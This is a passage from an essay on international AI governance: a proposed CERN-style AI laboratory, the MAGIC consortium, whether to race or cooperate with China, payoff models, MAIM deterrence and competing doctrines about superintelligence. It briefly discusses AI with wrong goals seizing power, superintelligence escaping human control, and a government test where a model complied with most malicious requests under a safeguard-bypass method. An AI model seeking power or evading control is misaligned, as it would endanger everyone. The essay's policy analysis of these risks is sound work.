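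By July 2026 the collection had grown to 1,041 documents from nine bodies. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that these bodies want the same things but use different methods. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to approve a system before anyone uses it. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov concludes that governments can cooperate by accepting one another's methods as equivalent, without waiting for identical rules or a major agreement between the United States and China.

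The argument is persuasive for hospitals and farms, where countries can gain from joint projects whatever the two powers do. But the documents record only what governments intend. Testing whether the methods are equivalent would require comparing what happens when people in Jakarta and Nairobi challenge a decision made by AI. Governments can also agree on broad aims such as data protection much more easily than they can agree to stop building something.

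Turbov believes ASEAN has more influence over AI than its technology would suggest, because it brings American, Chinese and Indian initiatives together on its own terms. The November chip rule shows the limits of that influence, because Washington decides which chips the five countries that now face extra licensing can buy, and four of them belong to ASEAN.

### The proposal for a CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory, including the one Marcus proposes. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford a leading laboratory alone. It now has more than 20 member states, which together contribute well over a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. Each member has one vote on the governing council, regardless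 of how much it pays. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while universities around the world supply most of the scientists and help pay for the detectors. Countries can take part without joining. The United States, which is not a member, contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors.

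Much of this could work for AI. A joint laboratory could own a large computing centre, charge member countries according to national income, and give time on the machines to university researchers, who rarely have enough. If it bought 100,000 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each and replaced them every four years, the chips would cost $750 million a year. The laboratory would use about as much electricity as CERN does when its largest accelerator is running. A group of rich countries could afford that. Europeans already share the cost of supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, for which the European Union paid half.

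Critics reply that this would not be enough to compete. Leading companies already use several times as many chips and pay salaries that no international civil service could match. The objection is strong if the laboratory is meant to build the world's best model. But even without such a model, its scientists could do public-good research that companies neglect, such as studying how open-weight models behave, developing better tests or checking companies' claims about safety.

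The members would also have to decide who controls the laboratory. Equal votes are acceptable at CERN partly because no member pays most of the budget and its discoveries can't be made into weapons. If the United States supplied 60 percent of an AI laboratory's chips, it would be unlikely to accept one vote in 25. If votes followed contributions instead, the other members would be helping to pay for a laboratory that the United States controlled. The members could require both a majority of countries and a majority of contributions for important decisions, but that would slow decisions in a field that changes every few months.

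A joint AI laboratory might also have to keep its work secret from non-members. CERN can publish its results because they are of little use to an enemy. An AI laboratory that found a new way to break into computers could not safely publish it, and if it trained a powerful model, it would have to protect the weights from theft. If only American allies belonged to the laboratory, China might reasonably see it as a rival's weapons project.

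Membership can change, too. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. This did little harm to the remaining members' security because the physics was already public. Expelling a country from a joint AI laboratory could pose a greater security risk, since that country's scientists would keep what they had learned.

Some proposals involve secrecy. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. If the ban held, the race would end, because nobody outside could compete. But whoever controlled the laboratory would have a monopoly on perhaps the most powerful technology in the world, with no rival to restrain them.

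Supporters can answer that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies, whose managers foreign voters cannot remove. The laboratory could also encrypt the model's weights and split the key among nine governments, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone used the model. This would stop a single government from taking control, but not six governments acting together or an employee who copied the weights while the model was running. The arrangement would also require far more verification than any country has yet accepted for AI, since members would need to know that nobody was training a rival model in secret.

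A laboratory that only studied models others had already released would avoid most of these difficulties. It could publish nearly everything, so a country that left would take little unpublished knowledge with it. It would do much less to slow a race, but governments that have only just agreed to warn each other of accidents are more likely to build this kind of laboratory.

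## Whether to compete for the lead or to cooperate

A government that joined a shared laboratory or limited its AI companies would give up some of its chance to lead. The usual case against doing so has five premises, though few people who make it state them all:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. It matters a great deal who that is.
4. A country with a lead can spend part of it on safety.
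5. Trying to lead improves a country's chance of leading by more than it adds to the danger.

The US government accepts most of this. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Anthropic makes the same case more cautiously. It warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage".

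### The case for competing

Amodei believes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer does, and in an essay that Quartz reported, he called humanity's passage to it "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. But only a few companies can build frontier models today, and they need thousands of chips, so the governments that control those chips could delay everyone. Rendall and colleagues support Amodei's view over the longer term. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That makes a permanent ban doubtful, but it does not show that a country has to hurry, because a ten-year delay could still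 be very useful.

Those who believe a lead would last point mainly to AI doing AI research. Anthropic argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that its models will increasingly help build their successors. A small lead could then grow every month.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. To keep a large gap, the leader would also have to stop its rival from stealing its models. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by the strongest states.

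Recent leads have been small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those figures come from a ranking of which answers users prefer, so they are a weak measure of military or scientific ability. But the more recent estimate of a seven-month American lead is also modest. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Yet an open-weight Chinese model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at writing attack programs within five months.

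Five months could be enough time for a damaging hacking campaign, and past gaps may be a poor guide once AI does most of the research. Still, anyone who wants to race for a lead should be able to describe that lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy and alliances.

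Anthropic cares who leads mainly because powerful AI may remove a limit on repression by authoritarian governments, which have always needed people to watch and arrest other people. Anthropic also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

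These are good reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that elected governments want surveillance powers too, although an American company can at least challenge its government in court. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, it would hardly matter which country had built it.

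Some advocates of racing want a lead for the sake of safety. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to do so. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. The September accord with AI companies shows some interest in safety, but it does not slow anyone down.

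Another problem is that companies set the pace of AI development, and those in the leading country also compete with each other. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China, but its leading companies are only three months apart. A company that spends a year on safety will fall behind another American company, however far behind China is. The government could solve this by making all of them wait. A national lead therefore makes AI safer only with this kind of regulation, which many advocates of racing oppose.

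Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safety researchers do need advanced models to study and to help with their work, as advocates of speed argue, but they also need enough time to use them, and somebody has to be able to stop development if the tests go badly.

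### How much danger a lead is worth

Whether racing adds more to a country's prospects than to the danger depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose a government values a world in which it leads safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a world in which its rival leads safely at v. If d is the chance of disaster and q is the government's chance of leading when there is no disaster, its prospects are worth:

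(1 − d) × (q + (1 − q)v)

Without racing, let d be 10 percent and q be 60 percent. If racing raises q to 80 percent, the government should accept at most these chances of disaster:

| Value of a rival's safe lead (v) | Value of not racing | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 0.54 | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 0.9 (almost as good as leading) | 0.86 | 11.8% |

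The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about the danger can still disagree about racing. Someone who sees a Chinese lead as the end of freedom can accept more than 20 extra percentage points of risk, while someone who thinks it would be a disappointment should accept less than two.

The calculation also assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival speeds up just as much, the government's chance of leading falls back to 60 percent, but the extra danger remains. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring this security dilemma.

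Amodei's answer is to take away the rival's means of reacting. A country without enough chips cannot speed up much, however frightened it is. He told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he worries about the two countries being equally matched. His approach works while the controls hold and the country that is behind accepts its position. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state attacking another over apparently harmless research, but they think it might take the risk if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself.

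### The case for cooperating

The argument for cooperation has four premises:

1. Racing endangers the winner as well as the loser.
2. Rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster.
3. They can check agreements well enough.
4. Cooperation will not entrench bad governments or today's leading companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

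- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- The people who control AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens institutions until they collapse.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control.

Aligning AI with its developers' aims would directly prevent only the first of these dangers. The others also need laws, treaties and changes in how institutions work, and parliaments can't deliberate faster just because engineers are working faster. The winner of a race would face most of these dangers along with everyone else. A race could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the other country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and become quicker to fire.

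A supporter of racing can accept all this and still say that if China races anyway, most of the danger is there already, and an America that holds back merely loses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They argue that no government can be certain of this, because its own behaviour affects what the rival does. They make the argument with a table of payoffs, which they revise in three steps:

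| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a stag hunt. With the bottom row's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will too.

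Most of the change comes from the last step. Before that step, a country never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 by racing if its rival races. If joint restraint is worth 5, even the top row becomes a stag hunt, though a country would then need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back. The dangers of racing lower the confidence each side needs, but they are not the reason to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, so these thresholds are illustrative. Their argument depends on cooperation being worth more than racing while the rival holds back, and a government that expects to dominate the world if it wins will not rank the outcomes that way.

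During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The rivals shared an interest in this, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries should share solutions to AI alignment for the same reason, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A single government that found a solution could make everyone safer by publishing it.

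The comparison with missile locks is imperfect because an AI system that reliably does what its government wants is more useful to that government, including for war and repression, whereas a lock does not make a missile more powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in another context that evidence against an AI takeover could make catastrophic misuse more likely. Sharing an alignment method is probably still worthwhile if the rival would build the system anyway. The decision is harder if the rival is holding back because it fears losing control.

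Rivals may also disagree about how great the danger is. If several developers each estimate the risk for themselves, the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead, and everyone bears the risk. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A shared interest in avoiding disaster does not help much until even the least worried government believes the danger is real.

### Whether a deal would hold, and whom it would protect

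Inspectors could probably detect a large training run by tracking chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish such verification from enforcement, which makes cheating less attractive. Economic sanctions are the usual enforcement tool, but a government that expected AI to let it dominate the world might accept almost any sanction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few people have proposed anything stronger in detail.

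In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power threatens to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence. A power would start with sabotage and cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but are unsure whether it is wise. If companies learned to protect their data centres from hackers, only missiles would remain. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that a secret project was close to success. And as algorithms improved, developers would no longer need large data centres that an enemy could find.

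No agreement can be verified perfectly, so negotiators have to decide how much cheating they could withstand. Moderately good checks are enough if cheating would gain a lead of only a few months and inspectors would notice within weeks, but almost no checks would be good enough if a few weeks of secret work would be decisive. The belief that one side could gain a sudden, lasting advantage therefore makes agreements harder to trust, as well as making racing attractive.

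The premise that cooperation will not entrench bad governments is the weakest of the four. China will not sign an agreement that threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, and Intelligence Rising's designers concluded that letting each state keep its form of government was critical to preventing attacks on the leader. Under Amodei's 2024 entente strategy, by contrast, authoritarian countries would receive a share of AI's benefits if they became democracies and would otherwise face a superior army, according to Transformer. A treaty between equals would give up that pressure to democratize.

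Racing might not get rid of those governments either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's plan for America to offer China a deal once American victory was certain. The deal included "guaranteeing noninterference in their affairs", so even a leading advocate of racing expected to leave the Chinese government in place. The plan would secure better terms for America, but America would have to run the race first.

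Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect a small start-up at first, but it would stop the start-up from overtaking the leaders by training a larger model. Countries could make the same complaint. At the 2023 summit in Britain, a Chinese vice-minister insisted that countries of every size have an equal right to develop AI. A deal between the United States and China that froze every other country's position would be hard to reconcile with that right. Negotiators could reduce the problem by giving limits an expiry date and letting other countries share in the benefits, but they could not eliminate it.

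### Competing on capability and cooperating on safety

Many people want the United States and China to keep competing to build better models and sell them to the world, while their experts work together to prevent accidents and misuse. Anthropic believes such work will go best if America has a large lead. That may be true of bargaining, since the stronger side can offer or withhold more, but scientific exchange is different because researchers learn most from people who work with equally advanced systems.

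Competing while cooperating works only for safety research that does not also help a rival compete. In their 2025 paper on technical cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Ben Bucknall and colleagues found two kinds of work especially suitable: research on verification, such as ways to show how someone is using a set of chips, and shared protocols, such as an agreed procedure for reporting an incident. Such work makes later agreements easier without making models much more capable. Inspection methods still need careful design to avoid exposing the inspected party's secrets.

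Joint tests for dangerous abilities are riskier. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge of how to build one, and a rival could learn from the questions. Two governments could avoid this by agreeing on how to run such tests and report the results while keeping their own questions secret. They would learn less about each other's models, but they could compare methods.

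The main objection to combining competition with cooperation is that competitive pressure may lead companies to abandon their joint commitments. Engineers can agree on a careful testing procedure, but their managers may skip it when a rival releases a better model. Companies can keep sharing incident warnings under such pressure because doing so requires little sacrifice, but they are more likely to drop long tests before release unless a law or treaty also makes the rival wait.

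### Cooperating only with allies

Amodei's September essay proposes slowing AI development at home while putting pressure on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. These controls are meant to make the slowdown possible by keeping China from catching up in the meantime.

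This plan could begin immediately because it does not need China's agreement. It also avoids most of the verification problem, because American officials can inspect American companies. But China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, understandably, since the plan asks China to accept a permanent disadvantage and offers no promise of restraint once America is far ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach to Chinese AI could cause a conflict and derail work on a global safety framework.

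Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes the plan from the other side, agreeing with Trump that winning comes first. Existing estimates suggest that the plan would help China only a little. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting law to cause a two-month delay, which would use up only part of a seven-month lead, though a longer pause might use up all of it.

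Most people who want to stop AI development do not want America to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Critics who call every slowdown a surrender are therefore arguing against a position few of their opponents hold.

Cooperating only with allies makes sense if China would refuse any fair agreement, and it can reduce competitive pressure among companies in the allied countries. If China would accept a wider agreement, an allies-only one is a poor substitute, because the export controls give China reason to think the slowdown is a trick.

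### Does talk create the race?

Companies have often cited the threat of China when asking for things they wanted anyway. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan. Every policy proposal mentioned China, even a request to loosen copyright rules on training data.

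Lobbyists with opposing aims also appeal to competition with China. Anthropic says America will stay ahead by keeping chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything could get it done.

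This is strong evidence that talk of an AI race is useful to companies, but weaker evidence that such talk caused the policies, since the Pentagon might have bought the same software without it. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, though it also criticises Anthropic.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of an AI race does most harm by weakening regulation. He calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win and plans to deal with the consequences later. He thinks all three of its assumptions are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development a lot, and that the lead brings more security than the rules would have.

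Some people who take the race seriously share his doubt that the rules would set America back much. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that current safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that is even roughly right, most of the rules now under discussion would not decide who wins, though a long pause or a strict limit on training runs could.

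Appeals to an AI race do not always prevent regulation. California's governor vetoed the bill that Andreessen Horowitz had opposed, but the state adopted a narrower law on frontier models in 2025. That year Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters said America needed to beat China. China also regulates AI. Abiri reports that in 2023, partly to help its companies, Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept compulsory security assessments and political controls on content.

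Defenders of the race narrative can reply that a claim may be true even if the people who make it profit from it. There is strong evidence that the rivalry is real. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. Anthropic reports that China has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that its army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

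Countries can compete over AI without racing to build superintelligence. The evidence supports a broad contest over industry, armies and exports, but does not prove that China has a crash programme to build AGI. China's main planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the country's latest five-year plan says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need.

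In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no race to AGI had begun: governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. Some of this has changed. China now reportedly controls foreign travel by leading AI staff, and several companies keep their best models closed. Yet Chinese developers still release strong open models, and the US government still licenses some advanced chips for sale to China. If talk of a race can help start one, these partial restrictions might be its early stages, but they are also consistent with ordinary commercial rivalry.

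### How expectations about AI decide the argument

Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' views into three doctrines. One of Amadori's three co-authors, Andrea Miotti, also helped propose the MAGIC laboratory, so the group is not neutral, but the categories are useful.

| Doctrine | Expectation | Policy it favours |
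|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The first country to build superintelligence will control it and be able to defeat everyone else | Get there first, or stop the rival |
| Extinction | Nobody will be able to control superintelligence in time | Agree not to build it yet |
| Replacement | AI will do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power | Ordinary competition, trade and regulation |

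People who hold the dominance doctrine and those who hold the extinction doctrine both expect overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence soon. They differ mainly over whether its operators can keep it under control. Progress in alignment would therefore strengthen the case for racing, while clear evidence that alignment methods fail would strengthen the case for an agreement. Experts are also divided over control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of AI that seeks power by 2043.

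The replacement doctrine gives little support to either a desperate race or a ban. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning, though people who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage would see the same sale as arming an enemy.

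Many experts, including Amodei, give some weight to more than one doctrine. Bauschard sees a tension between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his view that an American lead is essential to security. The two beliefs are compatible if neither danger is certain, but whether to compete or cooperate then depends on how likely each danger is.

An official who is unsure which doctrine is right can use the earlier calculation, in which racing raises her country's chance of leading from 60 to 80 percent and the chance of disaster without racing is 10 percent. Suppose she thinks racing would raise the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points if the dominance doctrine is right and by 40 if the extinction doctrine is right. If she considers a rival's lead half as good as her own country's, she should oppose racing once she thinks the extinction doctrine has more than a one-in-seven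 chance of being right. If she considers a rival's lead as bad as a disaster, she can favour racing as long as that chance is below one in two.
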